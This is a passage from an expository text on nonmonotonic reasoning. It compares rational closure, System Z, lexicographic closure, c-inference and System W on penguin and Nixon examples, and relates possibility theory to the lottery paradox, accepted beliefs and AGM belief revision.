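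If "all penguins are birds" is only a default, the two states that step 1 removed go in the lowest layer with the flying penguin, and the answers about Tweety stay the same.

The ranking now supplies the levels that possibilistic logic needed. Rewrite each rule as a classical implication, and give it as its certainty 1 minus the level of its most plausible exception:

| Rule | Most plausible exception | Certainty |
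| --- | --- | --- |
| if it is a bird, it flies | non-flying bird, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| if it is a penguin, it does not fly | flying penguin, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| if it is a penguin, it is a bird | none possible, 0 | 1 |

Adding "Tweety is a bird" with certainty 1 keeps the base consistent, and "Tweety flies" follows at level 1/3. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" instead supports both "Tweety flies", at level 1/3 because Tweety is a bird, and "Tweety does not fly", at level 2/3 because Tweety is a penguin. This contradiction gives the base an inconsistency level of 1/3, which removes the conclusion that Tweety flies, but the conclusion that it does not fly remains at 2/3. If the levels of the two flying rules were exchanged, the ranking would be wrong and the program would wrongly conclude that the penguin flies.

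These levels measure how specific a rule is, not how reliable it is. "Birds fly" has the low level of 1/3 because a more specific rule overrides it. "Penguins do not fly" would still get 2/3 even if it came from a hesitant informant. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade, in *Possibilistic Handling of Uncertain Default Rules with Applications to Persistence Modeling*, point out that a default rule does not include an assessment of how certain its conclusion is when it applies. A rule needs a further level to express that certainty.

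The table below compares the cautious conclusions from the three rules with those of the least specific ranking. No rule mentions colour, so the red and non-red versions of each state have the same level.

| Conclusion | In every ranking (System P) | In the least specific ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| birds that are penguins do not fly | yes | yes |
| birds are generally not penguins | yes | yes |
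| things that fly are generally not penguins | yes | yes |
| red birds fly | no | yes |
| red penguins do not fly | no | yes |
| things that do not fly are generally not birds | no | yes |
| non-flying birds are generally penguins | no | no |
| non-flying birds are generally not penguins | no | no |

Lehmann and Magidor discuss most of these cases and think the answers are right. For the last two rows, the rules contain no information about how many non-flying birds there are apart from penguins, and the ranking, though bold, gives no verdict either way. The row about things that do not fly is an example of what boldness adds. The rules are consistent with most non-flying things being birds, but that would make things without wings or feathers abnormal for no stated reason.

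### Rational closure and System Z

Two other lines of work arrived at this way of drawing conclusions around 1990. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranked the rules instead of the states. In his *System Z*, a set of rules *tolerates* a rule if some state is an example of that rule and breaks no rule in the set. The penguin rules tolerate "birds fly", because a flying sparrow breaks none of them. They do not tolerate "penguins do not fly", because every non-flying penguin is a bird that breaks "birds fly". System Z puts the tolerated rules in the lowest layer and repeats the test on the rest. Without "birds fly", the remaining rules tolerate "penguins do not fly", which goes in the next layer up.

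*Learning Possibilistic Logic Theories from Default Rules* (Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, 2016) describes the lowest layer as containing the most general rules, the next layer as containing their exceptions, and the layer above that as containing exceptions to those exceptions. Turning the rules into implications, with greater certainty for those in higher layers, gives the same possibilistic base as before.

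Lehmann and Magidor defined *rational closure* without using possibility degrees or layers of rules. They imagined two people who accept the same default rules but extend them to different sets of conclusions, each obeying the seven postulates. Either person may attack the other for drawing a conclusion that is missing from the attacker's own set. The other can answer by pointing to a conclusion about a more normal situation that only the attacker draws. One set is preferable to another if its supporter has an attack that the opponent cannot answer, and can answer every attack the opponent makes. The rational closure is the set preferable to all others. Every finite collection of rules has one, but some infinite collections do not.

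The least specific possibility distribution, System Z and rational closure all give the same conclusions. This match is informative because the argument between two people used to justify rational closure concerns which conclusions are reckless, whereas minimum specificity concerns which states one may call abnormal. Being sparing with extra conclusions about normal situations turns out to be the same policy as being sparing in calling states abnormal. The match doesn't prove that this policy is right for every subject, and Lehmann and Magidor themselves doubted that any single answer would suit all situations.

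Rational closure also takes little computation, since a program need not list the states. The program sorts the rules by checking whether each condition contradicts the classical versions of the remaining rules. "It is a penguin" contradicts the classical versions of "birds fly", "penguins do not fly" and "penguins are birds", so the rules about penguins belong above the lowest layer. Sorting n rules takes at most about n² satisfiability checks, or about ten thousand for a hundred rules, and the program can do it once, before any questions arrive. If every rule has the form in which a conjunction of facts leads to one further fact, each check takes polynomial time. The same procedure can test whether a rule follows in System P. It is enough to add a rule with the same condition and the opposite conclusion, then check whether that condition becomes impossible, an observation Lehmann and Magidor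 credit to Jürgen Dix.

Lehmann and Magidor then proposed rational closure as a minimum. They thought a sensible system should draw every conclusion that rational closure does, and could draw more as long as it still obeyed the seven postulates. Rational closure leaves out some conclusions that seem reasonable. For example, birds generally have legs, but it doesn't conclude that penguins do, because penguins are already an exception to the rule that birds fly. It can also be swayed by irrelevant rules. In a variant of the example about Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, it favours one side of the conflict between the rules about Quakers and Republicans because of other rules unrelated to that conflict.

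## Conclusions that are lost or wrong, and how they are repaired

Rational closure draws no conclusion about whether penguins have legs. This is an example of a failure that already occurs in possibilistic logic, where four statements are enough to produce it.

### Beliefs that drown

The warehouse investigator's three beliefs about the alarm and the guard contradict one another at level 0.3. Suppose the investigator also believes, at 0.2, that a van was parked in the yard. The other beliefs have nothing to do with a van, but 0.2 is below the inconsistency level, so the investigator cannot conclude that there was one. This is called the *drowning effect*. A contradiction prevents the use of every statement ranked at or below its level, including those that play no part in it.

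This happens because of how the states are ranked. In the most plausible states, the alarm rang and someone called the guard. Such a state has level 0.7 with or without a van, because its level depends only on the most certain formula it violates. The two states therefore tie, even though one satisfies every belief the other does and one more.

Default rules run into the same trouble. Benferhat and colleagues add "birds have legs" to the three penguin rules. The least specific ranking then places the different kinds of bird as follows:

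| Layer | Birds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | flying birds with legs that are not penguins |
| 2 | all other birds that are not penguins; non-flying penguins with legs; non-flying penguins without legs |
| 3 | flying penguins, with or without legs |

The most plausible penguins are the non-flying ones, and those with legs are as plausible as those without, so nothing follows about penguins' legs. This happens because the layer-building procedure drops a rule as soon as the new layer contains an example of it. A flying bird with legs is an example of both "birds fly" and "birds have legs", so the procedure drops both after the first round. When it places the penguins, only "penguins do not fly" remains. In possibilistic logic, the rule about legs has certainty 1/3, like "birds fly", and drowns along with it when Tweety turns out to be a penguin.

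Researchers call this *blocked inheritance*, because a class that is exceptional in one respect inherits none of the wider class's other properties. The blocking can extend to rules on unrelated subjects. Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting*, use the rule "dark objects are usually not visible at night". Rational closure applies this rule to dark objects in general but draws no conclusion about whether a dark penguin is visible at night.

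### How baseball settles a question about pacifism

Besides losing conclusions through drowning, the method can also draw unwarranted ones. Suppose the rules are "Republicans are not pacifists" and "Quakers are pacifists", and someone is both a Republican and a Quaker, as Nixon was. The least specific ranking does not settle whether that person is a pacifist, which seems right. Benferhat and colleagues then add that all Quakers are Americans, that Americans like baseball, and that Quakers do not. None of this concerns pacifism, yet the ranking now supports the conclusion that Republican Quakers are pacifists.

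The table gives the layer of the most plausible state of each kind:

| | Two rules | With the three added rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican, not a Quaker, not a pacifist | 1 | 1 |
| Quaker, not a Republican, pacifist | 1 | 2 |
| Republican Quaker, pacifist | 2 | 2 |
| Republican Quaker, not a pacifist | 2 | 3 |

Every Quaker is now an American who does not like baseball. This is an exception to the rule about Americans, so no Quaker can be in the top layer. That layer does contain Republicans who are not pacifists, so "Republicans are not pacifists" drops out after the first round. "Quakers are pacifists" has no examples there and stays in force for the second round. It is then the only rule left about pacifism, and it keeps Republican Quakers who are not pacifists out of the second layer.

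The procedure thus treats rules about Quakers as more specific than rules about Republicans because Quakers dislike baseball. This kind of inference works for penguins because they are a special kind of bird and the rules for penguins and birds conflict over flying. But Quakers are a special kind of American, not a special kind of Republican. If the added rules had instead been that all Republicans are Americans and that Republicans dislike baseball, the ranking would have supported the opposite conclusion about Nixon.

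### A bad ranking, or one ranking too few?

System P accepts only what holds in every ranking, so it draws no conclusion about Republican Quakers. In *Beyond counter-examples to nonmonotonic formalisms*, Benferhat, Dubois and Prade blame the error on the rules rather than on reasoning from a single ranking. They hold that the method picked the wrong ranking because the rules left out something the expert knew, and that the expert can always repair the rules.

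If a conclusion does not follow in System P, some ranking satisfies all the rules without supporting it. The expert can then add the condition that, in the case at hand, it is at least as possible for the conclusion to be false as to be true, and some ranking will still fit the enlarged set. Applying minimum specificity to that set gives a new ranking that does not support the unwanted conclusion. For Nixon, the added condition is that it is equally possible for a Republican Quaker to be a pacifist or not. A conclusion that does follow in System P cannot be retracted this way, because every ranking that fits the rules supports it.

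This shows that no single bad conclusion refutes the use of one ranking. But the expert has to notice the bad conclusion first, and a repair can bring in new conclusions. In an example from Benferhat and colleagues, an expert has stated only that birds fly and does not want to conclude anything about birds in Antarctica. The repaired ranking has flying birds from elsewhere in the top layer and all Antarctic birds in the layer below. This leaves open whether Antarctic birds fly, as intended, but it also implies that birds generally do not live in Antarctica.

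That implication happens to be true, but it comes from rational monotony, which every single ranking satisfies, and not from the expert. If birds fly and it is left open whether Antarctic birds do, rational monotony requires Antarctic birds to be untypical. If the expert instead wanted to leave open whether female birds fly, the repaired ranking would imply that birds are generally not female. System P yields neither "female birds fly" nor "birds are generally not female", whereas with a single ranking the expert can retract either one but not both. So the objection to a single ranking has some merit, though the Nixon case is not the best evidence for it.

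### Stating that one thing has no bearing on another

To give penguins their legs back, an expert can state that, among birds, being a penguin has no bearing on having legs. Benferhat and colleagues define this as *weak independence*. In the context p, the proposition q is weakly independent of r if

N(q given p) > 0 implies N(q given p and r) > 0.

In other words, if p generally brings q, then "p and r" still generally brings q. Since birds generally have legs, the statement amounts to adding the rule "birds that are penguins have legs". Non-flying penguins without legs then move from the second layer to the third, and it follows that penguins have legs.

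Independence in probability theory is symmetric, so if learning A does not change the probability of B, learning B does not change that of A. Weak independence is not symmetric, as the penguin ranking from the previous section shows. Birds are generally not penguins, but for a bird that does not fly, being a penguin is as plausible as not being one, so the belief that a bird is not a penguin depends on whether it flies. Learning that a bird is not a penguin, however, cannot overturn a belief that it does not fly, because birds in general are not believed to be flightless.

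Negation also behaves differently in the two theories. In probability theory, if learning A raises the probability of B, then learning "not A" must lower it. In possibility theory, we can give up a belief when we learn A but keep it when we learn "not A". For example, we stop believing that a bird flies when we learn that it is a penguin, but we keep the belief when we learn that it is not. Possibilistic independence requires only that we keep a belief after learning something new, whereas probabilistic independence requires that its probability not change at all.

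There are two stronger definitions of independence. Benferhat and colleagues define *strong* independence to mean that q holds given p exactly when it holds given "p and r", so r can neither destroy the belief in q nor create it. This fixes a problem with the weak definition, which makes a proposition that nobody believes independent of everything. An earlier definition by Dubois and colleagues requires the certainty of q to stay at the same level, which is too strict for default rules. If having legs is exactly as certain for penguins as for birds in general, then a legless bird is at least as likely to be a penguin as not, which contradicts the sensible rule that birds without legs are generally not penguins.

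Independence statements are laborious because the expert in effect adds each missing conclusion by hand, and must do the same for wings and beaks, and then again for ostriches. The expert also cannot declare everything independent, because saying that being a penguin has no bearing on whether a bird flies would contradict "penguins do not fly".

### Weighing the support for and against each statement

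Other repairs need no further input. One of them, which Dubois and Prade describe in their survey, works directly on a contradictory base. For every statement it records two levels: the highest level at which a consistent part of the base supports the statement, and the highest level at which a consistent part supports its negation. In the warehouse, before the phone log arrives, these are:

| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation |
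| --- | --- | --- |
| if the alarm rang, the guard was called | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| the alarm rang | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| the guard was not called | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| a van was in the yard | 0.2 | 0 |

For example, "the alarm did not ring" has support 0.3 because it follows from the rule about the guard and the colleague's impression that nobody called him.

A conclusion is *safely supported* if it follows from some minimal consistent set of statements whose lowest support is higher than the highest support for any of their negations. The conclusion about the van is safely supported because 0.2 is above 0. "The guard was called" is also safely supported, because it rests on the first two statements and 0.6 is above 0.3. "The guard was not called" is not safely supported. Safely supported conclusions never contradict one another.

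These conclusions do not always combine, however. "The guard was called and a van was in the yard" needs three of the statements, whose lowest support is 0.2 and whose negations have support up to 0.3, so the investigator may conclude each half but not the whole. The method also fails to show that penguins have legs. That conclusion uses the fact that Tweety is a penguin, and the flying rules together support the negation of this fact at 1/3. The rule about legs is also at level 1/3, and it would have to be higher for the conclusion to follow.

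### Counting the rules that a state breaks

Drowning happens because the ranking depends only on the worst violation. *Lexicographic closure* avoids this by counting the other violations as well. Booth, in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, credits it both to Benferhat and others in 1993 and, independently, to Daniel Lehmann in 1995. It starts from the layers of rules in System Z, where more specific rules are in higher layers. It compares two states by counting how many rules each one breaks in the highest layer, and the state that breaks fewer is more plausible. If they tie, it compares them on the next layer down, and so on.

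A non-flying penguin with legs breaks one rule, "birds fly". One without legs also breaks "birds have legs", which is in the same layer, so it is less plausible and we conclude that penguins have legs. The result is still a single ranking that obeys rational monotony. This settles one part of the dispute, because it shows that a single ranking can avoid drowning if it is fine enough. Lehmann proved that lexicographic closure keeps every conclusion of rational closure, except in odd cases where the rules make the condition itself impossible.

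In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Lehmann distinguishes two readings of a default. "Birds have legs" may mean that typical birds have legs, which implies nothing about penguins because they are not typical birds. It may also mean that a bird should be presumed to have legs unless there is evidence to the contrary, and this includes penguins. Suppose that Ann and Bob each normally come to rehearsals, and someone reports that at least one of them stayed away. On the typical reading the evening is abnormal and nothing follows, while on the presumptive reading we conclude that exactly one of them stayed away. Lehmann takes rational closure to formalise the typical reading and lexicographic closure the presumptive one, so he does not treat rational closure as simply mistaken.

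Lexicographic closure counts rules, so its conclusions depend on how the rules are written. From "normally Ann comes" and "normally Bob comes" it follows that Bob comes if Ann does not, and also that normally both come or neither does. If the second conclusion is added as a third rule, the first is lost, even though the new rule is redundant. This happens because, when Ann stays away, Bob's coming breaks the new rule and his staying away breaks the rule that he normally comes. Adding a redundant rule can also produce new conclusions. Lehmann grants that this is probably a drawback but argues that any presumptive reading has it.

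Counting broken rules is open to dispute. Suppose that Carla normally comes too, and we learn that either Ann and Bob both stayed away or Carla did. Under lexicographic closure, we presume that Carla stayed away, since this breaks one rule instead of two. The computer scientist David Poole had proposed comparing the sets of broken rules by inclusion. Neither set contains the other here, so his method doesn't favor either explanation. Lehmann chose to count because Poole's method violates rational monotony. People less attached to that postulate may well prefer Poole's answer, as there is no obvious reason why two ordinary absences should be less plausible than one regardless of who is absent.

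Lexicographic closure is also hard to compute. Lehmann expected it to require inspecting many sets of rules. According to *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026), which extends lexicographic closure to a logic of several standpoints, deciding whether a conclusion follows is P^NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call a satisfiability solver.

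### Impacts and sets in place of counts

Two newer methods avoid drowning without counting. In a *c-representation*, proposed by the computer scientist Gabriele Kern-Isberner, each rule is assigned a whole number, its impact, and a state's rank is the sum of the impacts of the rules it breaks. The impacts must be large enough for the resulting ranking to satisfy all the rules. Many choices of impacts usually work, and *c-inference* accepts the conclusions that hold under all of them. The impact of "birds have legs" must be above 0, so a legless penguin always ranks as more surprising than an otherwise similar one with legs.

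*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) introduces *System W*. System W uses the layers of rules, as lexicographic closure does, but compares the sets of broken rules as Poole does. One state is preferable to another if, in the highest layer where they break different rules, the rules it breaks are a proper subset of those the other breaks. If neither set contains the other, the states are incomparable. "If p then generally q" follows when, for every state with p and not q, there is a preferable state with both p and q.

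Komo and Beierle proved that System W satisfies all the postulates of System P. It also draws every conclusion of rational closure and of c-inference, and for some sets of rules it draws more conclusions than each of them. A proper subset has fewer members, so every System W conclusion also belongs to the lexicographic closure. System W therefore lies between the two closures, and it does not settle the case of Ann, Bob and Carla.

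Haldimann and Beierle later proved a result about rules on unrelated subjects that is more general than the recovery of legs in one example. Suppose a set of rules splits into two parts, each about a different subject, with no vocabulary in common. A method satisfies *syntax splitting* if its conclusions about one subject depend only on the rules about that subject and never change when information about the other is added. System W and c-inference have this property, but System P and rational closure do not, as the dark penguin example shows.

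The table compares the methods on the three test cases, taking every rule as a default:

| | Do penguins have legs? | Are dark penguins invisible at night? | Are Republican Quakers pacifists, given the baseball rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System P | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Rational closure | no verdict | no verdict | yes |
| c-inference | yes | yes | no verdict |
| System W | yes | yes | yes |
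| Lexicographic closure | yes | yes | yes |

The last column shows that any method that keeps all the conclusions of rational closure must also keep the bad ones. *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* accordingly lists the failure to preserve ambiguities as a remaining defect of a probabilistic version of lexicographic closure. Under c-inference, the rules about Quakers and Republicans can have any positive impacts, including equal ones, regardless of any rules about baseball, so the question stays open.

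But c-inference loses some conclusions of rational closure, and it is harder to compute, because a program has to reason about all the solutions of a system of constraints. Komo and Beierle report that for n rules the impacts may have to go as high as 2^(n−1), which is more than half a million for twenty rules. They describe System W as no harder than System Z, since its preferences come directly from the layers and the broken rules. That holds for a program that lists the states, but rational closure also has a procedure that works on the rules alone, and their argument does not provide one for System W.

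Like lexicographic closure, System W is sensitive to redundant rules, and it gives the same results on Lehmann's examples with Ann and Bob. Lexicographic closure corresponds to a possibility distribution, and so to a list of formulas with certainty levels, but System W in general does not. Komo and Beierle showed that for some sets of rules no ranking function reproduces System W's conclusions. Since System W obeys the postulates of System P, it must violate rational monotony in those cases.

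## Accepted beliefs and the lottery paradox

All the methods for default rules described so far let a reasoner join conclusions with "and". If birds generally fly and generally have legs, then they generally fly and have legs. The same step leads to a contradiction in a lottery, though it seems harmless for birds. Whether it is sound depends on how much confidence a reasoner needs in a proposition before accepting it.

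### Accepting a proposition

Dubois and Prade (2013, first published 1995) say in *Numerical representations of acceptance* that a reasoner accepts A when they are strictly more confident in A than in "not A". Confidence may be a probability, a possibility degree or any other measure that never ranks a proposition above one it entails. This condition for acceptance is the weakest reasonable one, since nobody should reason from A while finding its negation just as credible. For probabilities, it means that A is more probable than 1/2. For possibility degrees, it means that Π(A) > Π(not A), or equivalently N(A) > 0. The person looking for a colleague accepts that she is in her office (certainty 0.3) but not that she is in the library (certainty 0).

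Dubois and Prade's notion of acceptance agrees with that of L. J. Cohen, the philosopher whose degrees of provability coincide with certainty degrees. He distinguished believing that p, which is a disposition to feel that p is true, from accepting that p, which is a policy of using p as a premise. Someone with this policy will draw conclusions from all their accepted beliefs together, so the set of these beliefs should be *closed*, which means two things:

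- If someone accepts A, and A entails B, they accept B.
- If someone accepts A and accepts B, they accept "A and B".

The rule for consequences holds for any measure of confidence. If A entails B, then B is at least as credible as A, and "not A" is at least as credible as "not B". So if A is more credible than "not A", B is also more credible than "not B". The rule for conjunctions is more demanding, and probability can violate it. When someone rolls a fair die, "at most 4" and "at least 3" each have probability 2/3, but their conjunction, "3 or 4", has probability only 1/3.

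### A thousand tickets

Raising the threshold above 1/2 doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Henry Kyburg demonstrated this in 1961 with the lottery paradox:

1. Suppose we accept every proposition with a probability of at least 0.99.
2. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one of them will win.
3. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so we accept that it will lose. The same goes for each of the other tickets.
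4. By closure, we accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
5. We also accept that one ticket will win, because this is certain. Our accepted beliefs therefore contradict each other.

A stricter threshold does not avoid the paradox. Kyburg (2013) explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that a threshold of 1 − ε fails once the lottery has 1/ε tickets, however small ε is.

Possibility theory blocks the argument at step 3. Nothing makes one ticket's win more normal than another's, so all 1,000 outcomes have level 1. "Ticket 1 will lose" and "ticket 1 will win" are then both fully possible, so the reasoner accepts neither. The only thing they accept about the result is that some ticket will win.

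This is consistent but not very satisfying. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* calls the lottery an extremely reasonable place for default reasoning, since people who buy a ticket should carry on with their lives assuming it will lose. A ticket holder could rank "my ticket wins" below "another ticket wins" and so accept that they will lose. But that ranking does not follow from one that ranks all tickets equally, which gives both outcomes level 1. And no ranking lets someone accept that each ticket will lose, because at least one ticket must be at the top.

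### What closure in every context requires

Accepted beliefs should still be closed after the reasoner learns something new. A reasoner accepts A *in the context* C if "A and C" ranks strictly above "not A and C". The main theorem of Dubois and colleagues in their 2004 paper concerns reasoners whose beliefs are closed in every context. It has four premises about the reasoner's confidence:

1. If A ranks strictly above B, and B strictly above C, then A ranks strictly above C.
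2. If A ranks strictly above B, then anything that A entails ranks strictly above anything that entails B.
3. Every proposition that is true in at least one state ranks strictly above a contradiction.
4. In every context, if the reasoner accepts two propositions, they also accept their conjunction.

The theorem does not assume that the reasoner can compare any two propositions, or that ties are transitive.

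An important consequence is the *negligibility* condition. Let A, B and C be mutually exclusive:

If "A or B" ranks above C, and "A or C" ranks above B, then A ranks above "B or C".

To see why, take the context in which one of the three is true. The reasoner accepts "not C" in that context because it amounts to "A or B". They also accept "not B", which amounts to "A or C". By premise 4 they accept the conjunction, which leaves only A, so A ranks above "B or C". Conversely, negligibility and premise 2 imply premise 4, so negligibility is exactly the condition that closure requires.

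If A has a higher possibility degree than B and than C, it also has a higher degree than "B or C", because the possibility of "B or C" is the larger of the two degrees. The same holds for any number of alternatives, so a thousand barely possible failures are still barely possible taken together. Probabilities usually violate this property. If A has probability 0.4, and B and C are mutually exclusive with probability 0.3 each, A is more probable than either one but less probable than "B or C".

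According to the theorem, every confidence relation that satisfies the four premises has a corresponding family of possibility rankings. In every context, the reasoner accepts exactly the propositions that all rankings in the family support.

Suppose an inspector knows that Ann, Bob or Carl took a file. She thinks it more plausible that Ann or Bob took it than that Carl did, and has no further opinion. Leaving out ties, four rankings fit this:

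| Ranking, most plausible first | If Ann has an alibi |
| --- | --- |
| Ann, Bob, Carl | Bob above Carl |
| Bob, Ann, Carl | Bob above Carl |
| Ann, Carl, Bob | Carl above Bob |
| Bob, Carl, Ann | Bob above Carl |

Carl is never at the top of any ranking, so the inspector accepts that he is innocent. If Ann turns out to have an alibi, the rankings disagree about Bob and Carl, and the inspector no longer accepts that Carl is innocent. This makes sense, because she never compared Carl with Bob alone.

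One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Take a single possibility ranking and a context C, and let K be the set of the most plausible states in C. The reasoner accepts A in this context exactly when A is true in every state of K. If A is true throughout K, any state of C outside A lies at a lower level, so "A and C" ranks above "not A and C". If A is false in some state of K, "not A and C" reaches the highest level in C, and "A and C" cannot rank above it. If A and B are both true throughout K, so are "A and B" and anything that A entails. The beliefs are therefore closed, and they are consistent because K is not empty. For a family of rankings, the reasoner accepts the propositions that are accepted under every ranking. These are the propositions common to several closed sets, so they also form a closed set.

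The converse is harder to prove. Only strict comparisons between mutually exclusive propositions affect what a reasoner accepts, so the proof keeps only those. If the reasoner does not rank A above B, one can add the comparison "B above A" without contradiction and extend the result to a ranking of all the states. Some ranking in the family therefore does not place A above B, so the only comparisons that all the rankings share are those the reasoner began with.

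Dubois and colleagues conclude that acceptance is compatible with possibility theory and "virtually nothing else". Their theorem is slightly weaker: it shows that the accepted beliefs could have come from possibility rankings, not that the reasoner's confidence must consist of possibility degrees. They also note that the mathematics is close to earlier results on System P, whose cautious conclusions are those that hold in every ranking. Their contribution is to start from a person's confidence in propositions instead of from postulates about rules.

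### Probabilities that rise in big steps

A few probability distributions also satisfy the premises. In a *big-stepped* probability distribution, each state is more probable than all the less probable states together. One example is 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, for states s₁ to s₄, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4, 0.3 exceeds 0.1, and 0.06 exceeds 0.04. The table shows what someone accepts if they accept whatever is more probable than its negation:

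| Context | Probabilities of the remaining states | Accepted beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all four states open | 0.6, 0.3, 0.06, 0.04 | every proposition true in s₁ |
| s₁ ruled out | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | every proposition true in s₂ |
| s₁ and s₂ ruled out | 0.6, 0.4 | every proposition true in s₃ |

Before any news, each of the eight propositions true in s₁ has a probability of at least 0.6, and each of the other eight has at most 0.4. If two propositions are true in s₁, so is their conjunction, so the accepted beliefs are closed under conjunction. After the news that s₁ is false, s₂ plays the same role. In every other context, the most probable remaining state is also more probable than the others combined. The accepted beliefs therefore match those from a possibility ranking that orders the states by probability.

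Closure in the initial context requires much less. Dubois and Prade proved that it holds exactly when one state has a probability above 1/2 or two states have 1/2 each. If every state is below 1/2, the reasoner accepts of each state that it is not the actual one, which is the lottery paradox again. But closure can fail once the state above 1/2 is ruled out. For example, if four states have probabilities 0.6, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, ruling out the first leaves the others with 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325. Each is now below 1/2, so the reasoner's accepted beliefs contradict each other.

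A big-stepped distribution also allows ties only between the two least probable states. Suppose instead that s₁ and s₂ are equally probable and a third state, s₃, is less probable but still possible. Among these three states, "s₁ or s₃" is more probable than s₂, and "s₂ or s₃" is more probable than s₁, so the reasoner accepts both disjunctions. Their conjunction leaves only s₃. For the beliefs to be closed, s₃ would have to be more probable than s₁ and s₂ together, but it is less probable than either.

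Every ticket in a fair lottery is equally likely to win, so the distribution is as far from big-stepped as possible. Dubois and colleagues argue that this resolves the paradox, because nothing in a fair lottery is typical and so there are no default rules to reason from. They think default reasoning belongs in domains with clear regularities, where planes usually don't crash and houses usually don't collapse. They suggest finding such regularities by taking the smallest set of states that is more probable than the rest combined, setting it aside, and repeating the process with what remains. They expect this to produce one natural grouping in a domain with real regularities, whereas in the lottery any 501 tickets could form the first group. They conjecture that everyday domains can be grouped in this way.

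Kyburg discusses a biased lottery that raises a difficulty for turning probabilities into a ranking. Each ticket is slightly more likely to win than the one before it. Kyburg uses the example against the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Under Lehrer's rule, a reasoner accepts that the first ticket will lose, then the second, and so on, until only the last ticket is left and the reasoner accepts that it will win. A possibility ranking that copies the order of the probabilities leads to the same conclusion in one step, even if the last ticket's chance of winning is barely above one in a thousand. Someone who ranks states must therefore judge whether the gaps between them are large enough to ignore everything below the top, and an ordinal scale cannot record the size of the gaps.

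Big-stepped distributions are ordinary probabilities, which is an advantage when interpreting default rules. In *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999) used them to give System P a probabilistic meaning without the limits or infinitely small numbers that Adams's reading depends on. Paul Snow had considered such distributions shortly before.

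Other authors keep closure by choosing the threshold to suit the distribution. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) proved exactly when this works for distributions that give every state a positive probability. There must be a set of states K such that each state in K is more probable than all the states outside K together. Suppose four states have probabilities 0.4, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, and K contains the first two. Each is more probable than the states outside K, which total 0.25. With a threshold of 0.75, the reasoner accepts exactly the propositions that are true in both states of K, and these are closed under deduction. With a threshold just above 1/2, the reasoner would accept "s₁ or s₃" at 0.55 and "s₂, s₃ or s₄" at 0.6, but not their conjunction, s₃, at 0.15. If K has n states, its probability must be above n/(n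 + 1). If all the states are equally probable, K must contain all of them, so the reasoner accepts only what is certain.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb reached the same condition from a different starting point. In his theory, which *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) develops, a person's strongest belief must be stable, meaning that it stays probable enough whatever they learn that is consistent with it. Suppose "probable enough" means above 1/2. K's probability falls lowest when all its states except the least probable are ruled out and everything outside K remains possible. In the example this leaves 0.35 inside K and 0.25 outside, so K still has a probability of 0.58. In general, K is stable exactly when each of its states is more probable than all the states outside K combined.

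### The order in which beliefs are given up

The standard theory of belief revision also starts from closed belief sets. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is called AGM after their initials. It describes how a person should change their beliefs on learning a new proposition. They should believe the proposition and stay consistent. If it is consistent with what they already believe, they should add it and draw the consequences. If it conflicts with their beliefs, logic alone does not determine which ones to drop, so Gärdenfors introduced *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up.

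Dubois and Prade showed in 1991 that an entrenchment ordering is a ranking of propositions by certainty degree in which only tautologies are fully certain. A person's beliefs are the propositions with certainty above 0. Dubois, Fargier and Prade give the rule for revising these beliefs in *Comparative uncertainty, belief functions and accepted beliefs* (2013, first published in 1998). After learning C, the person believes A exactly when "if C, then A" was more entrenched than "if C, then not A".

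In the colleague example, C is "she is not in her office". "If she is not in her office, she is in the library" means the same as "she is in the office or the library", which has certainty 0.6. "If she is not in her office, she is not in the library" means the same as "she is not in the library", which has certainty 0.3. The first is more certain, so after finding the office empty, the person believes that she is in the library. Conditioning gives the same result. The person gives up "in the office" (0.3) but keeps "in the office or the library" (0.6) and "not abroad" (0.9).

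This rule uses the ranking and the news, but not the previous set of beliefs. Suppose two people believe the colleague is in her office, but one ranks the library second and the other ranks home second. They accept the same beliefs about the present situation, namely whatever follows from her being in the office, but they will disagree once they find the office empty. Dubois and colleagues argue in their 2004 paper that the AGM notation obscures this by making the new beliefs look like a function of the old ones. The notation has also led some people to think that a second revision is impossible because the entrenchment ordering is lost after the first. But if each piece of news is a fact about the same unchanging situation, the ordering stays in place, and a person who learns C and then D believes whatever they would have believed on learning "C and D" at once. The ordering needs to change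 only when the person learns something general, such as a new default rule, which AGM does not cover.

A reasoner whose beliefs come from several rankings does not satisfy all the AGM postulates. The inspector believes that Carl is innocent and has no opinion on whether Ann is guilty. Ann's alibi is consistent with everything the inspector believes, so under AGM the inspector should add it and keep her belief that Carl is innocent. Under the four rankings, she gives up that belief. Requiring her to keep it would mean requiring rational monotony, which in turn requires a single ranking.

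### Whether accepted beliefs should combine

Kyburg drew the opposite lesson from his paradox. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), he keeps the high-probability rule and gives up closure under conjunction. Suppose the lottery is just large enough for a single loss to reach his threshold. If asked whether a given ticket will win, he would answer "no". If asked whether two given tickets will both lose, he would say that he doesn't know, and give the probability. On his view, a valid argument commits someone to its conclusion only if they accept the conjunction of the premises, not merely each premise.

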